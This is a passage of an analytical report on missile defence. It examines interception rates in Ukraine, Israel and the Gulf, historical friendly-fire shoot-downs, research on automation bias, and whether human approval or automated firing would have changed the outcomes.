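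| Period | Missiles fired | Share intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, up to the summer | 128 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 37% | RUSI |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 18% | RUSI |
| November 2025 | 106 | about 30% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| January 2026 | not given | nearly 40% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | 118 | 30% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| March 2026 | 42 | about 35% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
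| April 2026 | not given | 17% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| May 2026 | 92 | 26% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| June 2026 | 94 | 41% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| July 2026 | 123 | 28% | Welsch |
| 83 days, September to November 2026 | 331 (estimate) | 8% | The New Voice of Ukraine |

These counts are only partly independent, because the number of interceptions nearly always comes from the Ukrainian Air Force. The analysts mainly sort the claims and put them in context. For June 2026, Welsch's 41 percent is almost the same as the Defence Ministry's 40 percent, which Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* (2026) reported.

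By the autumn of 2026, Ukraine's Air Force was no longer disclosing how many ballistic and hypersonic missiles Russia had launched. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists 11 Iskander-M and similar North Korean KN-23 missiles and one Zircon as intercepted, but gives no launch totals. Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, put the October interception rate at 7 percent.

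The 8 percent in the last row is slightly too low. Its 331 launches include 83 missiles classed as hypersonic, but its 26 interceptions match the official counts for Iskander-M and KN-23 missiles alone in September and October. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) also lists eight intercepted Zircons, and the October count adds one more. Including those nine brings the total to 35 of 331, or nearly 11 percent. Taken separately, the rate is about 10 percent for the ballistic missiles and at least 11 percent for the hypersonic ones, if those were mostly Zircons. On these rough numbers, the Zircon, a hypersonic cruise missile, was no harder to stop than the Iskander.

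The results were also more uneven than the averages show. The table combines August and September 2025, but the Financial Times put the rate at 37 percent in August and 6 percent in September. Ivaniuk's data for September 2022 to October 2025 cover 345 attacks with Iskanders or Kinzhals. Ukraine intercepted none of these missiles in 273 of the attacks, and all or most of them in 18. In the summer of 2025, six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. January 2026 was the best month since August, yet The Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week* (2026) reported a night that month when Ukraine stopped two of 18 ballistic missiles.

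### Steeper dives, decoys and salvos

In May 2025, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said that Russia was improving its ballistic missiles, which made them harder to intercept, according to TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. The most common explanation is a steeper final dive. Missile Matters points out that software changes alone could produce a steeper dive, so Russia would not have had to redesign the missile.

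A missile that climbs higher and dives more steeply gives the crew more time to decide but leaves the interceptor less time at the end. Iskanders usually stay below about 50 km, but RUSI cites a Russian report of one that climbed to 100 km on its way to a target 140 km away. On a simple arc without air resistance, a missile that peaks at 50 km would fly for about 200 seconds, and one that peaks at 100 km for about 285. The higher missile would fall through its last 20 km in about 15 seconds instead of 23. The crew would therefore have more than a minute longer to detect the missile and decide, while the interceptor would lose about eight seconds at the end, when its own guidance is already automatic.

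The extra speed also helps the missile dodge, because the sideways force available to it grows with the square of its speed. RUSI considers this explanation plausible but questions it because the PAC-3 has hit medium-range targets much faster than an Iskander in tests. The missile in the example would also stay below Mach 5, within the limit of about Mach 6 implied by the PAC-3 MSE's own speed.

Better decoys are another possibility. The Iskander can release six of them from its base, and improved software might let them deceive the interceptor's radar. RUSI found no concrete evidence for this beyond the reports of software upgrades.

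RUSI finds saturation unconvincing as a general explanation for Ukraine's missed intercepts. Saturation would matter more to the argument for autonomous defence, because people might approve intercepts too slowly when many weapons arrive at once. On 29 October 2025, Russia attacked with more than 700 drones and missiles, and Ukraine stopped none of the nine ballistic missiles among them. But many Iskanders hit targets that no other weapon was attacking at the time, and ballistic missiles are easy to pick out by their speed and height. On some readings of the data, Ukraine did better against larger groups of Iskanders, when it should have done worse if slow approvals were the main problem. That comparison is imperfect, since Russia probably sends its largest salvos at cities such as Kyiv, where the Patriots are.

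Some of the missiles met no defence. Ukraine has six Patriot batteries according to RUSI, or seven or eight according to Missile Matters, far too few to cover the country. An Iskander that hits a town without a battery counts as a missile that got through, even though no one there could have decided to intercept it. RUSI tried to correct for this by looking only at places with a known Patriot launcher. The interception rate there also fell, to 15 percent in 2024, and around Odesa it did not exceed 30 percent in any month of 2025.

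The short flights do put pressure on crews. An Iskander fired from 200 km away takes about 200 seconds to arrive. If the defence detects it after a minute and, as in the air-base example, needs 35 seconds for tracking and identification and 35 for the interceptor, a person has about 70 seconds to decide. That is enough time to approve a shot under standing orders, but not to discuss it with headquarters.

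### Twelve interceptors a month

A shortage of interceptors explains the record of 2026 better than any feature of the attacking missiles. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation thinks the January peak in Ukraine's interception rate may reflect a delivery of PAC-3 interceptors. The rate halved in April, after the United States and its allies had used large numbers of Patriot missiles in the war with Iran, and the foundation thinks the two are probably connected. The rate recovered in June, but on 6 July Ukraine stopped no ballistic missiles during a major attack on Kyiv, which the foundation reads as a sign of a critical shortage.

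President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in October that the United States had supplied 12 Patriot interceptors a month in 2026 and that Ukraine needed 150, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. supplied Ukraine with just 12 Patriot interceptor missiles per month* (2026). Even those deliveries were in doubt by late November. The Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 interceptors, and its sources described empty launchers. The dispute continued in December. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine still lacks the Pentagon's approval for missiles against Russian ballistic strikes*, reports that NATO says nothing is blocked and cites what allies have paid for and received, while Kyiv points to batches that Washington has not cleared.

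This supply tightly limits the defence. Twelve interceptors a month is roughly 33 over the 83 days in the table. If the crews fired one at each missile and never missed, they would stop 10 percent of the 331 missiles that Russia is thought to have launched. The actual interception rate, with the Zircons included, was nearly 11 percent, so the crews must also have drawn on older stocks or other systems. A machine that approved every shot instantly could hardly have raised that rate, because the crews had so few interceptors to fire.

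Shortage also makes crews less likely to stop each missile. When Patriot first arrived, they often fired two or three interceptors at one missile. According to Missile Matters, they now probably fire one. UNITED24 Media describes the same practice. Missile Matters cites a reported hit rate of 60 to 70 percent for the PAC-3 MSE before the decline in late 2025. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, firing a second interceptor raises the chance of at least one hit to between 84 and 91 percent.

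Russia increasingly relies on ballistic missiles and Zircons to exploit the shortage, according to the conflict monitor ACLED (2026). Welsch reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia temporarily stopped producing Kinzhals, partly to make more Iskander-Ms, about 65 a month. Ukrainian jamming had also sent some Kinzhals far off course. Russia seems to prefer the Iskander-M, an ordinary ballistic missile, to the Kinzhal, which it advertised as hypersonic, when the same factories could make either.

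### Minutes of warning in Israel

Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, along with drones and cruise missiles, and nearly 200 that October. In the 12-day war of June 2025 it fired around 550, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. Missiles launched from central Iran travel about 1,500 km to reach Israel, which takes around ten minutes.

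Israel's civil-defence alerts indicate how early the defenders detected these launches. In June 2025, people often received a phone message about ten minutes before expected impact, telling them to stay near a shelter. Sirens followed in the threatened areas, typically 90 seconds before impact in the centre of the country. A message that early must have gone out within a minute or two of launch, or even before it if intelligence had revealed the preparations. The sirens came much later partly because the authorities wanted to send only the people in danger to shelter, and could narrow the area as tracking improved.

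The crews of Israel's Arrow system, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, must also allow time for the interceptor's long flight. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to reach its target. If the defence detects the launch after one minute, needs 35 seconds to track and identify the missile, and must fire four minutes before impact to meet it in space, a person has more than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

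Israel put its interception rate in June 2025 at 86 percent. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, describes Israel's results across all of these attacks as comparable to a 92 percent rate. The October 2024 attack is hard to reconcile with a rate that high. Analysts who studied satellite images counted about 30 impacts on Nevatim air base alone, roughly one for every six missiles that Iran had fired at the whole country. The defenders may have let some missiles fall on ground that was cheap to repair, too many missiles may have arrived at once, or some may have evaded the interceptors. The public evidence does not show which of these happened, or how many of the missiles that hit Nevatim the defenders tried to intercept.

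### The Gulf had less time and did better

In the war that began on 28 February 2026, Iran attacked its neighbours, which its missiles could reach in much shorter flights. A missile travelling 400 km, a little more than the distance from Bandar Abbas to Abu Dhabi, arrives in just under five minutes. Yet by 10 March, the United Arab Emirates said it had intercepted 241 of 262 ballistic missiles. Nineteen of the other 21 fell into the sea, and defenders usually don't fire at missiles that will land harmlessly. If the official figures are right, the Emirates stopped all but two of the missiles that would have hit its territory.

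These numbers come from one government and cover the first 11 days of a war. The Institute for the Study of War argues that a large undercount is unlikely because Gulf residents routinely post pictures of impacts. In a later, less favourable assessment, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park described the interception rates as high but imperfect and noted that some attacks had caused casualties and extensive damage to bases.

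Emirati crews had far less time than Israeli ones and only a minute or so more than a Ukrainian crew facing an Iskander from 200 km away. If lack of time had been the main reason missiles got through, the Emirates should have done much worse than Israel and perhaps not much better than Ukraine. The Emirates had other advantages over Ukraine, including two THAAD batteries that can fire before Patriot has to, far more interceptors, and probably less agile missiles to stop. None of these advantages involved faster decisions, though the difference in results can't be credited to any one of them.

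Iran also tried to destroy the defenders' sensors. An attack on 1 or 2 March apparently destroyed the radar of a THAAD battery at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, more than 800 km from Iran. All five of the radar's trailers appeared destroyed or badly damaged, according to a CNN report carried by the American broadcaster KTVZ. Two more THAAD radars may have been hit in the Emirates, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. The Aviationist (2026) reported that satellite images showed damage to a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar, but not whether it still worked. The Space Review also reports damage to an American E-3 radar aircraft on 27 March.

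Experts told ABC News (2026) that such losses could reduce the advance warning the network provides. This would shorten decision time even if the missiles stayed the same. But the Institute for the Study of War found on 11 March that interception rates had not changed significantly. Satellites could still detect the launches, and other radars could cover part of the gap. It is unclear whether later losses had a larger effect.

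The attacks used up interceptors quickly. In June 2025, American forces reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s in 12 days to help defend Israel. By July 2026, the United States had used about 65 percent of its pre-war Patriot interceptors and had fewer than 1,000 left, according to CSIS estimates in Army Times (2026). The THAAD stock had fallen by 38 percent to between 234 and 278, which implies that 140 to 170 were gone. Fox News reported a higher estimate of 190 to 290 in the spring, so the totals are uncertain.

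Park warns that the smaller stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptors. They might fire one interceptor where they would once have fired two, or leave a less important target undefended. Software can apply such priorities, but people have to choose them and revise them as the stock shrinks, because an automatic defence following outdated rules could use up its interceptors too quickly.

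### What the crews decided

A Patriot crew can run its battery in a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. In both modes, software does most of the tracking and classification and calculates when to fire. Neither Ukraine nor the Gulf states appear to have said how often their crews used the automatic mode. Even less is public about Arrow and THAAD, which both rely on software to plan interceptions. There is no public record of the extent to which crews let that software fire on its own in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

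Officers writing about the problem describe very short times. In *Hypersonic Weapons on the Front Line*, Shiffer (2023) estimates that a NATO system working alone would have "a mere three minutes" to complete the whole sequence against a hypersonic weapon, from finding it to assessing the shot. Shiffer expects networked sensors to provide more time. Under the time allowances used in the air-base example, a person would have nearly two of those three minutes.

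Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson go further, writing that operators have "mere seconds" and that hypersonic weapons compress decisions "beyond human limits", though they give no measurements. They still want a human to make the decision, with AI combining the data, assessing threats and presenting options.

They also list the questions an operator must answer, and few of these need to take time during the attack. Commanders can decide beforehand which places to defend and how many interceptors to fire at each missile. Software can immediately check whether a battery has a suitable interceptor. Ukrainian crews already simplify the choice of interceptor by keeping PAC-3s for ballistic missiles and using the older PAC-2s mainly against aircraft and cruise missiles, according to Army Recognition. The remaining question is whether the warhead is nuclear, which a radar can't determine however long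 the operator waits.

None of these accounts identifies a missile that got through in Ukraine, Israel or the Gulf because a person approved the interception too late. It may have happened without being reported, since governments have little reason to publicise such a failure and outside observers can't tell a crew that hesitated from one with an empty launcher. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft are easier to document. For example, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

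Missile Matters asks for the number of interceptions that Ukraine attempted, which would separate missiles that nobody fired at from missiles that an interceptor missed. To find out whether slow decisions explain any of the missiles that nobody fired at, investigators would also need each battery's logs, showing when it could first have fired, when an operator approved the shot, and how many interceptors were left in its launchers.

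## Mistaken shoot-downs: what time pressure and automation each did

Air defence crews have repeatedly shot down airliners and friendly aircraft that they mistook for attackers. These mistakes can support either side of the argument over autonomous defence. Hurried people misread screens and pass on wrong reports, which seems to favour automation. But automated systems also misidentify aircraft, and hurried operators may accept the result without checking it.

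Official inquiries have examined five mistaken shoot-downs: an airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, two coalition jets in the Iraq war in 2003, an airliner over Tehran in 2020 and an American fighter over the Red Sea in 2024. None of these aircraft flew at close to hypersonic speed.

### Vincennes: the radar was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby when the Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military jets also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about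 four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute to make the final choice.

The crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 because of a reading from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. An operator received a code that Iranian F-14s used, but only once. The equipment may still have been set to listen to the area around Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left that area, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

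The crew then made a second mistake. A petty officer reported several times that the airliner was descending towards the ship, and he was shouting by the end, but the ship's recorded data show it climbing steadily. It was above 13,000 feet when Rogers decided to fire. The petty officer's console would have shown the climb. So would that of the officer advising Rogers on air threats, but he passed the reports on without looking at it. He told the investigators that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure that an attack is under way rejects information that doesn't fit.

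The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending had mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last of these reports may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. Both thought Rogers had acted reasonably given what he had been told, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran.

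The USS Vincennes's shoot-down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is the best evidence for the view that hurried people are the problem. Crowe wrote that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate, so the errors about altitude arose as the crew read their screens and reported to the captain. Software that read the altitude directly would not have made those errors.

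But it would still have needed a rule about what to shoot. A rule for sea-skimming missiles would have excluded an airliner four kilometres up, but a rule for attacking aircraft might well have included it, because it came from a military airfield, headed for the ship and gave no friendly reply. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

The time pressure came partly from the misidentification. Rogers believed he had to fire before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, because an F-14 might carry air-to-surface missiles and he wanted room for a second shot. He would have had no such deadline if he had known it was an airliner. His superiors had given him permission to fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. At the five to six miles a minute that Crowe cites, the delay lasted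 about two minutes, during which the crew became more confident in the misidentification.

### Patriot in 2003: the label was wrong

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's screen had shown an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) states that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

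The British board of inquiry found faults with both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes it could have used to query the aircraft. Most of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the crew had limited awareness of the air traffic around them.

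The board also criticised the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. They covered the many types in use around the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The board wanted criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

According to The Register (2004), a report by the British defence minister Ivor Caplin blamed a "system error" against a backdrop of "inexperienced US troops". His ministry's accident summary, however, describes the crew as fully trained. The problem was the content of their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

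Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, reports that crews had been keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. When a ballistic missile track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready, so by Scharre's account the officer's order led to a shot that the officer had not meant to approve.

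The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection during the war. Patriot batteries engaged all nine, with at least eight successes. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

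That ratio makes even rare errors dangerous. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes a fraction *p* of friendly sorties for missiles. The share of its alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{N_m}{N_m+p\,N_f}$$

where *N_m* is the number of missiles and *N_f* the number of friendly sorties. Two false alarms in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which sounds excellent. But with only nine real missiles, it means that two alarms in every eleven are false. To bring that down to one alarm in a hundred, the error rate would have to be about one in 450,000.

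IFF can't supply that accuracy by itself. If it had failed on only one friendly sortie in a hundred, 410 sorties would have gone without a friendly reply, compared with nine missiles. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly" in practice, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

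The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, along with better identification and safe return corridors for aircraft. The recommendation does not fully support either side of the argument, because more control takes time and the board accepted that a heavy missile attack might not leave any.

### Flight 752: the launcher was misaligned

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after it had taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The Guard Corps used a Tor-M1, a mobile launcher with its own radar. Iran had attacked American troops in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation.

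The Boeing 737 began its take-off roll at 06:11 and the operator fired shortly before 06:15, according to FlightGlobal. He therefore had less than four minutes to decide, and probably much less, since he can't have detected the aircraft before it was in the air.

Iranian investigators traced the mistake to the crew's failure to realign the system with north after the launcher last moved, which put every bearing on the display wrong by 105 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from the airport to the southeast appeared to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, and the operator classified it as a threat. Janes (2020) reported that he tried to notify a coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the message did not get through. He then fired without an answer, which procedure did not allow, according to the Iranian report quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752*.

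He then had another chance to reconsider. DW reports that he launched a second missile 30 seconds after the first, having seen the target continue on its path. It also reports that Iranian investigators believed he could still have recognised an airliner despite the wrong bearing. The aircraft's transponder was broadcasting its identity.

This explanation comes from Iran, which shot the aircraft down. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada called it plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it (*Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, 2021). A Canadian forensic team also thought a misalignment likely, but placed more of the blame on the operator's commanders (Global Affairs Canada, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*). The launcher had probably been operating for six hours, and other flights had left the same airport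 during that time. If the operator had discussed those flights with his command, as Iran's protocols required, the error should have been obvious.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that software chose the target. People had set up the instrument wrongly, so it displayed the wrong direction, and someone then broke the rule that should have caught the mistake. An automatic defence that checked transponders would not have shot down the airliner, but one that relied on direction of approach would have had the same 105-degree error.

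### Gettysburg: the crew had enough time

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The Houthis had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night, and Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed one aircraft after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

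Several systems that should have identified the jets were unreliable. Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the data link that shares aircraft positions between ships and fighters had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

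The people on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were on their way back. Some of the crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so when two contacts appeared without a friendly identity, it was easy for them to conclude that the contacts were hostile. As with the Tornado, a fault had removed the friendly reply, and the crew took the missing reply as a sign of danger.

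The Navy's investigators found that watch crews across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

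The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shoot-down. Equipment problems also contributed. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

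Events after the first launch are direct evidence about whether a human veto works. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit and word of a possible mistake began to spread, but the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had fired its second missile within about a minute of the first, and the investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped that second shot.

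Supervisors of an automatic defence would have the same job, often with less time to do it. An operator would have about 11 seconds against the Mach 2.5 sea-skimming missile discussed earlier.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. The incident is easy to misuse as evidence. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" but did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft.

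Three days after US F-15s were shot down in Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said the general consensus was that a Patriot battery was responsible, and drew a warning about AI from it. By then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the episode had told reporters that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the safe ejections suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind.

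Toropin still attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences in December 2026. None of these accounts establishes that an automated system chose the targets, so the loss doesn't count as a failure of automation. If the fighter theory is right, a pilot made the mistake, possibly when he was close enough to look at the aircraft before firing.

On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft brought down a US Air Force F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports the military's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire. The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats, but the preliminary finding does not include how long the crew had to decide or what their instruments showed.

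### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine without checking it. It covers two kinds of error: missing a problem because the machine gave no alert, and following a wrong recommendation despite having better evidence available.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond to a computer aid's mistakes in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some of the students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, the students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though it contradicted gauges they knew to be reliable.

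The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the second kind of error. If Patriot crews rejected wrong labels as often as those students rejected wrong advice, a human check would stop about one mistaken shot in three. The comparison is loose because the students had no military training and were in no danger if they waited.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that high levels of automation suit rigid tasks in which the system rarely fails. In military command, where conditions keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable, she wanted operators to take an active part in decisions, not just approve the results.

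Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system, and recorded when people changed their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also mattered.

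These results suggest that deference comes partly from training, so armed forces have some control over it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to trust their system, so they most resemble experimental participants who have been told that the adviser is excellent. But Horowitz and Kahn surveyed members of the public, and it is unclear how far the pattern holds for a trained crew that thinks a missile is coming.

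In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argued that the US Army's approach to Patriot and the US Navy's approach to Aegis led their crews to perform differently, although the hardware was similar. The Navy keeps people more closely involved. But a few weeks after the report came out, Gettysburg's crew fired at their own carrier's jets, so closer involvement is evidently not enough if the crew don't know which of their instruments are broken.

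### What would have prevented each loss

The table gives a judgement on whether more time for the crew, or a different person holding the authority to fire, would have prevented each loss. Better identification would have prevented all five, almost by definition, so the last column lists the specific improvement that the evidence suggests for each.

| Loss | More time | Different authority | Most useful better identification |
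|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 (1988) | Doubtful | Probably not | A display showing whether the aircraft was climbing |
| Tornado (2003) | Probably | Probably, if headquarters had been reachable | Narrower missile criteria and a cockpit warning of IFF failure |
| Navy F/A-18 (2003) | Unclear | Possibly | A check on the ballistic missile track against other sensors |
| Flight 752 (2020) | Possibly | Yes, if the launcher could not fire without approval | Correct alignment, or a check of the transponder |
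| Super Hornet (2024) | Probably not | Possibly | Working IFF, or a warning that it had failed |

More time is a weak remedy for mistaken shoot-downs. It would probably have saved the Tornado, because the evidence was about to change on its own. On Vincennes and Gettysburg, the correct information was already on board, and an extra minute would have helped only if something had prompted the crews to check it.

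A second approver is useful if they have independent information. Rogers's superiors gave him permission to fire, but they relied on his ship's reports, so they repeated his mistake. The coordination centre in Tehran had the flight plan and civil radar data for flight 752 and could have corrected the operator in one sentence. The Tornado case is similar because the battery's headquarters had a wider picture of the air traffic.

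The case for pre-delegation therefore depends partly on whether the superior has information that the crew lacks. Skipping the call loses little if the superior only repeats what the crew has reported. But if the superior can see something the crew can't, pre-delegation removes a safeguard, and a data link that puts the superior's information on the crew's screen would be a better way to save time. A launcher that can't fire without approval would have saved flight 752, but it would also be useless in a war whenever the radio failed.

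### Does a human check help at all?

Shoot-downs are a biased sample of decisions about whether to fire, because an inquiry follows when a person approves a bad shot, while a person who refuses one usually leaves no public record. Accounts of these cases do mention a few refusals. Gettysburg did not fire at the third jet. A witness quoted by The Register described a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running in during the 2003 war and shouting "Don't shoot!" Without a count of such episodes, nobody can calculate how many mistaken shots human supervision prevents. The Senate committee's proposed database of failures and near misses would begin to provide that count.

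Even an unreliable human check may be worth having when there is time for it. In 2003 the Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, so any human approvals involved did not cause any interceptions to be missed. If the decision time is a minute and the check takes ten seconds, a crew that catches only a third of the false alarms is still better than no crew. When the delay would let a real missile through, the mistaken shots that the check prevents have to be weighed against the interceptions it loses, and the balance depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

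A rule that allowed automatic fire only at objects above Mach 5, like the one considered earlier for regional defence, would have spared all of these aircraft if the system had measured their speeds correctly. Crews mistook the aircraft for fighters, cruise missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which fly closer to the speed of ordinary aircraft.

The exception is Lieutenant White's F/A-18, which a Patriot system classified as a ballistic missile even though an F/A-18 can't reach Mach 2. If the system's track was false, the speed would have been false too, so a rule to fire only at fast objects would not have protected the aircraft. Such a rule depends on accurate speed measurements, so an automatic defence would need a second, independent sensor to confirm the track before it fired. Confirmation takes time, but it can be much quicker than waiting for a person.

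## Golden Dome: interceptors in orbit and automated firing

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a missile shield for the whole United States, which his administration soon named Golden Dome. The most disputed part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit that would hit enemy missiles during the boost phase, while their rockets are still burning. Emil Michael's 90-second figure came from this idea. A long-range missile burns for three to five minutes, and in that time the defence would have to detect the launch, identify the missile, decide whether to fire, and get an interceptor to it. This short burn time, rather than hypersonic flight, makes the case for automatic fire stronger here than for any other defence against long-range missiles.

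### The programme in late 2026

The president's order asked for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept" (quoted in Stein, Lewis and Lair, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026). In practice, that means a very large number of armed satellites in low orbit.

Intercepting a missile in its boost phase is attractive because the missile has not yet released any decoys. Later, in space, the defence has to tell warheads from decoys. Lamb and Grego, the physicists who chaired and co-chaired the American Physical Society's study of missile defence, write in *Golden Dome* (2025) that the Pentagon has made little progress on this. Interceptors on land, ships or aircraft mostly can't reach a missile from a safe distance before its boost phase ends, so the planners want interceptors in orbit.

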